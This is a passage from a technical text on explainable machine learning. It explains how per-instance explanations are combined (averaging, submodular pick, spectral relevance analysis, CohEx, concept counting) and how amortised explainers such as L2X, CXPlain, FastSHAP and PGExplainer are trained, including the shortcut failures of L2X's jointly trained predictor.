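Looking for a rule that holds across many instances takes the least computation when an analyst reuses explanations already computed for individual instances. Their scores fit in a table $W$ with a row for each instance and a column for each feature, so $W_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ in instance $i$. The analyst can average the rows, choose a few representative ones, group them, or count how often explanations recur. Most of this needs no further runs of the target model.

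### Averaging

Many explanation methods run the model on randomly altered inputs, so their scores vary a little from run to run, and averaging reduces this noise. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, liken averaging explanations over similar instances to the common practice of averaging several weak models to make predictions more stable. Suppose each score equals a true effect, plus a constant bias $\beta$, plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in the mean of $n$ scores has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, averaging over 100 instances reduces it to 0.02 but leaves the bias at $\beta$.

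Opposite effects cancel in an average, and averaging over images can also blur causes whose position varies from image to image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give an example with *heatmaps*, pictures that show the score of each pixel. A neural network's heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse in some photographs of ships and the sails or the bow in others. The average heatmap highlights the centre of the picture because photographers tend to put ships there.

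Averaging heatmaps works when the cause stays in the same part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that summarises small patches of the picture. It relies on water to recognise boats, and its average heatmap for boats highlights the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is.

### Choosing representative instances

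One can also show a person a few of the rows instead of merging them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a procedure for choosing these rows, called *submodular pick*, together with the explanation method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the target model on what remains, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Versions close to the original text count for more in the fit. The formula is limited to a small number of words, and its weights are those words' scores.

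Submodular pick ignores the signs of the scores and gives each feature an importance:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|}$$

A feature that explains many instances gets a higher importance, but because of the square root, a feature used in 100 instances counts only ten times as much as a feature used in one. The *coverage* of a set $V$ of instances is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

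$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,|W_{ij}| > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\bigr]\; I_j$$

A second instance with the same features adds no coverage. The aim is to find the set of $B$ instances with the highest coverage, where $B$ is the number the person is willing to read.

Here is a table with three instances and four features.

| Instance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Coverage alone |
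|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 |
| **Importance** | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | |

Suppose $B = 2$. Submodular pick greedily adds the instance that raises coverage most at each step, so it takes the middle instance first. Either of the others then adds one new feature of importance 1, for a total coverage of 3.83. The best pair is the first and third instances, which together use all four features and reach a coverage of 4.83.

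With three instances we could check every pair, but there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten instances from a thousand. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the greedy choice is fast and always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage. In the example it reaches 79 per cent. The guarantee holds because coverage is *submodular*, which means that the more instances the set already contains, the less a given new instance can add.

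Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the chosen instances help people judge a model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects. They then removed many misleading words and trained a second classifier, which scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone choosing by accuracy on the posts would therefore pick the classifier that does worse on the web pages. People with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both classifiers on a few documents. They identified the better classifier more often when the documents were chosen by submodular pick than when they were chosen at random.

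In another experiment, people crossed out words that they thought should not matter, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the worse classifier without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages rose, again by more when people saw documents chosen by submodular pick than when they saw random ones. One of the misleading words was "Posting", a shared cause that a person can recognise from a few explanations. It occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

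However, the procedure leaves readers to work out what the chosen explanations have in common and which other instances each one applies to. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) addresses the second problem by replacing LIME's linear formulas with rules, which make clear which instances they apply to. In tests on two tabular datasets, choosing the explanations with submodular pick greatly increased the number of instances they applied to, at the same precision.

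Ignoring signs can also hide differences in how a word affects predictions. In the film-review example, "bad" raised the score of "not bad" and lowered the score of "bad". Once submodular pick has chosen "not bad", adding "bad" doesn't increase coverage, because the word already counts as covered. The reader then doesn't see the contrast that would show what "not" does.

The procedure can also be slow. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that it needs a LIME explanation for every instance before it can choose any. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. At that speed, 10,000 images would take about 69 days, though current hardware would shorten this considerably.

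### Grouping heatmaps

If a model uses different features in different situations, grouping inputs by their explanations can separate the situations. In the three-bit model, for example, grouping inputs by whether $a$ or $b$ has an effect separates them by the value of the switch $g$. Researchers also group prompts to language models by their attribution patterns.

Lapuschkin and colleagues built a procedure of this kind for images, called *spectral relevance analysis*. It uses heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a model's output and works backwards through its layers. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share of the output. Spectral relevance analysis has four steps.

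1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, such as "horse", and shrink them all to the same size, for example 20 by 20.
2. Link two heatmaps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Write $A_{ij} = 1$ for a link and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. (The experiments used a rescaled version of $L$.)
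4. Use the eigenvalues to decide how many groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps have one link between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If we also link 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second still suggests two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so an analyst looks for a jump like this rather than counting zeros.

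Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 images. A Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network had similar average precision on horses, 80.45 and 81.60 per cent, so one could not tell from their scores that they worked differently. But the Fisher vector heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice in the corner of the picture, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

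About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's predictions. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one main group, so finding the tag depended on clustering the explanations.

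The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that makes each picture square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only after clustering the heatmaps. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

A cluster is not yet a cause. The source tag is one cause, but it produced two clusters, presumably because shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same shape puts the tag in different places. Somebody has to guess what the members of a cluster have in common and then test the guess by intervention, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the padding. The result also depends on how many clusters the analyst asks for, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision.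 (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that rely on shortcuts.)

According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), looking at individual heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Clustering can find shortcuts but can't fully rule them out either, because a shortcut the model uses on three images out of a thousand may not form a visible cluster.

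### Cohort explanations

Meng and colleagues identify two more problems with grouping instances by their scores. Instances with similar scores may have little else in common, so a group can be hard to describe. An instance's scores also depend on data from outside its group. SHAP fills in missing features from a background dataset, and LIME alters inputs in ways that may take them outside the group. Two models that behave identically on every member of a group can therefore get different explanations for that group.

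Their method, CohEx, looks for *cohorts*, groups of instances with similar feature values and similar explanations.

1. Choose some instances at random as centres, and assign every instance to the nearest centre.
2. Recompute the scores of each instance using only data from its own cohort, and average them within the cohort.
3. Add or remove centres so that the scores in each cohort become more alike, and reassign the instances.
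4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result overall.

The quantity to minimise is the mean squared distance between each instance's scores $w(x)$ and the average $\bar{w}_j$ of its cohort $X_j$, plus a penalty for using more cohorts than the user asked for:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\sum_{x \in X_j} \bigl\lVert w(x) - \bar{w}_j \bigr\rVert^2 + \text{penalty}$$

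Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with other methods on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, using SHAP scores and four cohorts. VINE clusters the scores alone, REPID splits the data with a decision tree, and the "single pass" method clusters as CohEx does but never recomputes the scores. To measure leakage, they randomised the model's outputs outside a cohort and recorded how much the cohort's explanation changed. The last column shows how well the cohorts from repeated runs agree, on a scale where random groupings score about zero.

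| Method | Distance within cohorts | Leakage | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| Single pass | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

Comparing the distances is not quite fair, because CohEx changes the scores that it then groups. The drop in leakage is more convincing. CohEx also had the least leakage on the other two tasks, a small synthetic medical example and images of handwritten digits.

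The medical example shows why recomputing the scores can matter. The model predicts a disease from age and family history, and LIME ranks age higher for almost every patient. Methods that only rearranged those scores never found a region where family history mattered more. CohEx found one, and the model's decision in that region does depend mainly on family history.

CohEx's weak point is the agreement between runs, which was only 33 per cent on the digits. An analyst who runs it twice may get two quite different sets of cohorts, each of which could look convincing by itself. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Until somebody solves it, the cohorts are best treated as hypotheses to test on held-out inputs.

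### Counting explanations that recur

We can count how often an explanation recurs only if two different images can have the same explanation. Pixel scores are almost never identical across images. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sets of concepts, such as "taxi" or "forest".

An image classifier has an *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a *head*, which turns that list into a class. Canizales and colleagues use CLIP to find which direction in the space of these lists stands for "forest". CLIP is a model that gives similar lists of numbers to images and to captions that match them. They run captions such as "a photo of a forest" through CLIP and average the resulting lists. A linear formula, fitted on training images, translates the classifier's lists into CLIP's,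 and another translates CLIP's lists into the classifier's.

To erase "forest" from an image, they make the smallest change to its numbers in CLIP's space that brings the score for "forest" to zero and keeps the scores for other concepts the same. They then translate the result back and run the head on it. They also tried two existing erasure methods. SpLiCE rebuilds the numbers from a few concepts, leaving out the erased one, and LEACE removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the concept.

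With erasure they can search for two kinds of explanation:

- An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is sufficient, so that the class stays the same when everything outside the set is erased.
- A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the class.

"Smallest" means that no concept can be dropped from the set. One image can have many such sets. One search found an average of over 10,000 abductive explanations per image for satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture. Canizales and colleagues therefore gather images on which the model does the same thing, such as all the cars it classifies correctly, and count how many images each explanation holds for. One of their search procedures also tries the explanations found on each image on all the others.

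A few explanations are very common. For cars that the network ResNet18 classified correctly, the concept "taxi" alone was sufficient in 86 per cent of images. For frogs that CLIP itself classified, "reptile" was sufficient in 94 per cent. For cats, the most common abductive explanation in the network VGG19 was "milk", at 57 per cent. In each of the four behaviours that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, at least one erasure method yielded five or fewer explanations that together covered every image, excluding those whose class stayed the same even when the whole vocabulary was erased. With CLIP and 150 concepts, the excluded images could make up as much as a quarter of the dataset.

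To test whether the common explanations depend on the particular images, they define *Generalizability@K*. They split the images of one behaviour at random into two parts, list the $K$ most frequent explanations in each part, and compare the lists $T_1$ and $T_2$:

$$\text{Gen@}K = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

If two lists of five explanations share four, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/7, or 0.43. Canizales and colleagues computed the score for $K$ from 1 to 5 and found that the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases, for both correct and incorrect classifications. Long explanations tend to score lower because two explanations that differ by one concept count as completely different.

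They argue that such overlap is very unlikely by chance, as there are thousands of possible explanations. That is true, but the main worry is overlap caused by the method or the dataset. If the erasure method makes the same mistake on every image, the mistake will appear in both lists and raise the score. Both parts also come from the same dataset, so a shortcut such as the source tag would easily pass the test. The test shows that an explanation doesn't depend on which images were sampled, but not that it is right or would hold for photographs from another source.

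Another of their checks better tests whether the explanations are specific. When they pooled images from several behaviours, each explanation held for a much smaller share of the images. An explanation that applied to any image would have held for as large a share as before.

### Why concepts make images comparable

Every procedure in this section assumes that a column of the table means the same thing in every row. This is usually false for pixels and word positions. The same pixel, for example, may show a sail in one picture and sky in another. Ribeiro and colleagues had this problem with submodular pick. They wrote that importance for images has to measure something comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, and left that to future work. Meng and colleagues could compare heatmaps of digits directly only because every digit in their dataset is centred and cropped.

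A concept such as "sea" has the same meaning wherever the sea appears in the picture, so it can have its own column. The price is that an explanation can only mention concepts in the vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues used 150 to 300 words per model, taken from common words in image captions. If "copyright notice" is not on the list, no amount of counting will reveal that a classifier relies on one. (Another option is to learn the concepts by training.)

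### Errors in the original scores

Combining explanations can't add information that the original scores left out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, and no patch is responsible for the tone of the whole picture. Combining many LIME explanations of this model therefore wouldn't reveal that it relies on sepia tone.

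If the scores contain a systematic error, combining them may even make the error look more trustworthy. In the brain-scan example, blacking out any region pushed the classifier towards "healthy". Averaging would not remove that error, and it would recur in so many scans that counting would make it look like a shared cause. Submodular pick is also vulnerable to one-off errors, because a feature that LIME selects by mistake in a single instance still adds to coverage. The procedure may then choose that instance because of the mistake.

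The concept explanations depend on the erasure method in the same way. For the correctly classified cars, the most common contrastive explanation covered 89 per cent of images with LEACE but only 19 per cent with the researchers' own method, and the two explanations used different concepts. The results for misclassified trucks differed less between methods, with "taxi", "van" or "civic" (presumably the Honda) as the top contrastive explanation. An analyst could reasonably conclude that something car-like affects these mistakes, but not that the concept "taxi" specifically does.

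The claim of sufficiency also has a problem. To check that a set is sufficient, the search should try every combination of the other concepts, but it only tries erasing all of them at once. This is enough if restoring a concept never moves the class away from the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, and the class stayed the same in between 53 and 99 per cent of cases, depending on the behaviour. Some of the sets are therefore not strictly sufficient. Canizales and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations don't need this assumption.

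Translating to CLIP's space and back can itself change an image's concepts. In one check on VGG19, the measured strength of "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 before any concept was erased.

Finally, Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove from the photographs the concepts named in contrastive explanations, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships. The classifier kept the same class for 96 per cent of the edited images, although the classes should have changed if the explanations described what is visible in the photographs. The concepts were still present in the encoder's numbers, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers them from the rest of the picture. Alternatively, the direction labelled "sea" may partly represent something else, such as the ship. In either case, the explanation describes a direction inside the model, so it would be a mistake to tell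 a user that a photograph must show water to be classified as a ship.

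## Training one explainer on many inputs

Combining explanations requires computing one for every instance first, which can take a long time. Researchers have avoided this cost by training a second network to produce the explanations. An *amortised explainer* is a network that trains once on many instances and then explains a new one in a single pass. (To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses.)

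A network can explain new inputs accurately without learning what the inputs have in common, even though it uses one set of weights to produce all the explanations. Some explainers have scored well by encoding the model's prediction in their output instead of explaining it.

### Paying once for many explanations

To build an amortised explainer, developers first choose a target, such as the Shapley values or the ten most informative words. They then train a network on many instances until its outputs come close to the target, and after that they run it once for each new input. If an explanation from scratch costs $c$, a pass through the network costs $e$ and training costs $T$, the network is cheaper when the number of instances exceeds

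$$\frac{T}{c-e}$$

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports timings that we can put into this formula. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, its explainer took 146 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values separately for each instance, took 1,089 minutes to explain the same number. Training the explainer therefore saves time overall if there are more than about 135 images to explain. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, training took 694 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454 minutes per 1,000 images, so the threshold is about 1,530 images.

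The time saved depends on how slow the alternative is. GradCAM, which uses a network's gradients, explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.38 minutes with no training. The amortised explainer would have to explain about two million images before its total time, including training, matched GradCAM's. Compared with methods this fast, the reason to train an explainer has to be that its explanations are better.

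### L2X

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which picks a fixed number $k$ of features for each instance. Its target is the set $S$ of features with the highest *mutual information* with the target model's output $Y$:

$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(Y \mid X_S)}{P(Y)}\right]$$

This measures how much the selected features reduce our uncertainty about the output. To calculate it, we would need the probability of each output given only the selected features, for every possible selection. L2X therefore trains a second network, the *predictor* $g$, to guess the target model's output from the selected features. The predictor's average log-probability can't exceed that of the true probabilities, so raising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The explainer and the predictor train together to maximise

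$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y P_m(y \mid X)\,\log g\bigl(V(X)\odot X,\; y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $P_m$ is the target model's output, $V(X)$ is the explainer's mask for $X$, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask value. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of inputs and run the target model on them. The step doesn't need correct answers.
2. Let the explainer give every feature a weight, and draw up to $k$ features at random, with higher weights more likely. (L2X uses a smooth approximation of this draw, so that small changes in the weights have small effects that training can follow.)
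3. Set the other features to zero and give the result to the predictor.
4. Adjust both networks so that the predictor gives more probability to the target model's output.

After training, the explanation of a new input is simply the $k$ features with the highest weights.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier of film reviews, which average 231 words. When they gave the classifier only the ten words that L2X had selected, its prediction stayed the same for over 90 per cent of the test reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier on 84.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 83.3 per cent for people who read the full reviews. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches preserved the classification 95.8 per cent of the time. L2X also explained 10,000 instances faster than LIME or SHAP, even including its training time.

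### CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, separated the calculation of the targets from the training. For each training instance with correct answer $y$, they remove one feature at a time and record how much the target model's loss rises. They then turn the rises into shares:

$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \mathcal{L}\bigl(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr) - \mathcal{L}\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \Delta\varepsilon_j}$$

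The explainer takes $x$, outputs its own shares, and learns to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of proportions differ, between its shares and the target shares. Calculating the targets for $N$ instances with $p$ features takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the target model, or 1.97 million runs for 10,000 images divided into 196 patches each.

For "not bad", suppose the correct label is "favourable" and the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the classifier gives it. The loss is 0.36 for the full review, 2.30 without "not" and 0.92 without "bad". The rises are 1.95 and 0.56, so the shares are 0.78 for "not" and 0.22 for "bad". But if the correct label were "unfavourable", removing either word would lower the loss, so both rises would be negative. The formula as written would then divide one negative number by another and give positive shares of 0.61 and 0.39 to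 words that had made the prediction worse.

The main benefit of the trained explainer may be that it needs only the input. Calculating the shares directly also requires the correct answer, which users seldom have for a new input. Schwab and Karlen note that anyone who has the answers can use the calculated shares and skip the explainer. Speed may matter less, since $p+1$ runs per instance is often practical.

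The CXPlain paper tested its explainer by masking the pixels the explainer ranked highest and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. On 100 test images of the digits 8 and 3, CXPlain did about as well as DeepSHAP, the best competing method. On 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras, it did significantly better than LIME. An explainer network designed for images did significantly better than a plain one.

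They also trained several explainers on random resamples of the training set and used the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. With as few as five explainers, this spread correlated with the size of the ranking errors on unseen digits, so it can help someone decide whether to trust an explanation of a new input.

Schwab and Karlen call their objective causal because it follows the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which one variable causes another if leaving out the first makes the second harder to predict. They point out that the scores show what improves the target model's predictions, not what causes the outcome in the world.

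### FastSHAP

FastSHAP predicts Shapley values without calculating any for training. It relies on a second definition, in which the Shapley values are the scores whose sums best match the outputs for partial inputs, with a particular weight on each subset of features. The scores must add up to $v(F) - v(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature minus the output with none.

In "not bad", the scores $a$ for "not" and $b$ for "bad" must add up to 0.20. With "not" alone the output changes by −0.10, and with "bad" alone by −0.40. The two subsets have equal weight, so we minimise

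$$(-0.10 - a)^2 + (-0.40 - b)^2 \quad\text{with } a + b = 0.20$$

The solution is $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.05$, the same Shapley values that we got earlier by averaging over orders.

Jethani and colleagues use this squared error as the loss for a network $\phi$ with weights $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

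Here $y$ is the class whose probability needs explaining. A training step has four parts.

1. Draw an instance, a class and a subset $S$ of the features, using the Shapley weights for the subset.
2. Run the network to get a score for every feature.
3. Shift all the scores by the same amount so that they have the right total.
4. Calculate the squared error for $S$ and adjust the network to reduce it.

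Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the exact Shapley values. In practice, the network's outputs come close to those values. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per input to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP, and the fastest alternative needed 200 to 500.

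The FastSHAP paper uses two indirect tests for images because exact Shapley values would take too much computation. The first test removed the highest-ranked regions first and tracked how often a separate network still agreed with the target model. On Imagenette, FastSHAP scored 0.51, where lower is better, against 0.52 for GradCAM, 0.60 for CXPlain and 0.68 for KernelSHAP. The second test revealed the highest-ranked regions first. FastSHAP scored 0.79, where higher is better, and a version of KernelSHAP scored 0.82.

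FastSHAP still requires a choice of $v$. By default, it fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses. It can also fill in missing features by intervention, and in a test on bank marketing data its speed advantage was similar with either choice.

### PGExplainer and Gem

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. To explain a prediction, researchers usually look for a small part of the graph that accounts for it. An early method, GNNExplainer, starts this search from scratch for every graph.

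Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced it with PGExplainer, which trains one small network to score every edge:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}\bigl([z_i; z_j]\bigr)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors the target model computes for the nodes at either end of the edge. PGExplainer is more likely to keep an edge with a higher score. During training, it samples a subgraph using these probabilities, runs the target model on it, and adjusts the scoring network to keep the prediction close to the original one. The loss is a sum over all the training graphs, and the trained network can then score the edges of a new graph.

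This formula is closer to a shared rule than a list of words is. For example, if the target model computes similar numbers for the nitro group (NO₂) in different molecules, the formula gives the group's bonds similar scores in all of them. Luo and colleagues report a relative improvement in AUC of up to 24.7 per cent over the best earlier method. AUC measures how well the scores separate the right edges from the rest.

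Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, object that PGExplainer needs access to the target model's internal numbers. Their method, Gem, only needs its outputs. It uses the same kind of target as CXPlain:

1. Delete each edge in turn and record how much the loss rises.
2. Keep the edges with the largest rises, subject to rules that suit the data. In molecules, for instance, the edges must form a connected piece.
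3. Train a network to produce this piece from the whole graph.

Lin and colleagues report that their method explains predictions up to 30 per cent more accurately, in relative terms, and up to 110 times faster than competing methods. Both papers' headline figures are best cases, so typical gains are smaller.

Lin and colleagues also found a weakness in how Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Luo and colleagues assumed that NO₂ and NH₂ groups cause the mutations, and left out molecules without them. After checking the dataset, Lin and colleagues concluded that this assumption might not be reasonable. At best, such a test shows that an explainer finds the expected cause in molecules that contain it. It doesn't cover molecules that the target model classifies for some other reason, where a supposed shared cause would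 fail to hold.

Training one explainer for many graphs has since become common enough that *PAGE* (2024), which presents another such method, divides the field into explainers that train on many instances and those that treat each instance separately.

### What the explainer has generalised

Suppose we train a network to output the individual effects in the three-bit model, where $g$ selects whether $a$ or $b$ becomes the output. It could learn the formulas $b-a$, $1-g$ and $g$ for the effects of $g$, $a$ and $b$, and be right on all eight inputs. For $g=0$, $a=1$, $b=1$, it would output 0, 1 and 0, as in the table of effects. Someone reading these outputs would learn nothing that isn't already in the table. The rule may be in the network's weights, but a network that had memorised the eight rows would give the same outputs.

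The network has learned to compute individual effects for many inputs, but the training objectives don't require it to find a shared cause. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible L2X explainer picks, for each input separately, the features that best predict the model's output. The best FastSHAP explainer outputs each instance's Shapley values, and the best CXPlain explainer outputs each instance's shares. Other instances affect these ideal outputs only through the data used to fill in missing features or to estimate what the visible ones predict. Better training therefore brings the explainer closer to the separate explanations it replaced, including any that conflict. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP scores also apply to a perfect FastSHAP network.

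Chen and colleagues accurately describe L2X as a method that "*globally* learns a *local* explainer". An auditor with a million loan applications may want one explainer that explains each application separately. But to find out what the explanations have in common, the auditor would still have to group or count them, or restrict the explainer so that it can only express shared rules.

### Sharing weights reduces noise

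In a network of limited size, sharing weights makes one instance's explanation depend on other instances, which can improve it. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained explainers on inaccurate estimates of the scores that took little compute to produce. They found that the explainers' outputs were much more accurate than those estimates.

This works because of a property of squared error. Suppose an instance's true score is 0.25, and a cheap estimate gives 0.05 or 0.45 with equal probability. The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.25. More generally, write $a(x)$ for the true score, $\tilde a(x)$ for the noisy estimate and $\hat a(x)$ for the network's output. If the estimates are right on average,

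$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat a - \tilde a)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat a - a)^2\bigr] + N$$

The variance $N$ of the noise doesn't depend on the network, so training on the noisy scores has the same optimum as training on the true ones. The network is typically trained on only one estimate per instance, but because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it in effect averages their estimates. Unlike a plain average over the dataset, a network can smooth the noise and still give the word "bad" different scores in different reviews.

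Bias in the estimates doesn't average out, so if every estimate in the example were 0.1 too high, the network would learn 0.35. Covert and colleagues confirmed this by training explainers on estimates from SGD-Shapley, which is known to be biased, and the resulting explainers were poor. In the brain-scan example, an amortised explainer would learn the error caused by blacking out regions and repeat it on new scans.

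The gains were large with unbiased estimates. An explainer trained using 512 runs of an image classifier per training image was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 runs per image. When both approaches had the same total computation, including training, the explainer had lower error on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. Its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's. Explainers trained to imitate LIME were also more accurate than their noisy labels, but this was harder to achieve because the size of LIME's scores varies a lot between inputs.

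Covert and colleagues also tested how well such networks do on unseen inputs in a related task, predicting how much each image in CIFAR-10 contributes to the accuracy of a model trained on that dataset. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the accurate values, compared with 0.58 for the noisy estimates. Its error was only slightly larger on images outside its training set than on images in it.

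The same smoothing might hide rare behaviour. If a model uses a shortcut on three images in a thousand, an explainer that treats those images like their neighbours could smooth the shortcut away as noise. Recalculating some explanations from scratch, especially for unusual inputs, is a safer way to find such cases.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

L2X trains its explainer and predictor together, which leads to a serious failure. Consider a classifier that sorts images into classes A and B. Two of the pixels are black or white at random, whatever the class, and the classifier ignores them. The explainer sees the whole image and is then allowed to show the predictor one pixel.

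| Classifier's output | Pixel shown | Value of that pixel |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | black |
| A | first | white |
| B | second | black |
| B | second | white |

The predictor soon learns to answer A whenever the first pixel is visible and B whenever the second one is. It is always right, so its log-loss is zero and the training objective is at its maximum, even though the pixel's value has nothing to do with the class. If someone had picked the pixel at random, the best predictor would be right half the time, with a log-loss of 0.69.

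L2X should score a selection by $P(Y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the output given the values of the selected features. A predictor that trains alongside the explainer can instead learn the probability given those values *and the fact that the explainer chose them*. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes the related point that L2X can be interpreted as mutual information only if the predictor gives the correct output probabilities given the selected features.

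*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained L2X to show a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. There are 784 pixels and ten digits, so the choice of pixel can easily encode the digit. They also proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best explainer under a penalty on the number of features shown never shows more than one.

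A second failure is that the explainer can leave out switches, which are features that only decide which other features matter. In the three-bit model, it can show only $a$ when $g=0$ and only $b$ when $g=1$. The predictor repeats whichever bit is visible and is always right, although $g$ never appears in an explanation. Jethani and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each branch of a switch uses a distinct set of features. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. A jointly trained explainer would show the scan or the X-ray and leave out the troponin result.

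Chen and colleagues had included a switch in their own tests, and L2X scored better than the other methods. But they measured the median rank of the five relevant features among ten, and the best possible median is 3. An explainer that ranks the four features of the active branch first and the switch last also gets a median of 3, so this test couldn't detect the omission.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

The remedy is to train the predictor on features that the explainer didn't choose. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, and train the predictor $q$ on what remains. The explainer then looks for a small set $s$ of features that maximises

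$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\,|s|\bigr]$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty for each feature shown. Since the predictor never adapts to the explainer's choices, it can't learn a code.

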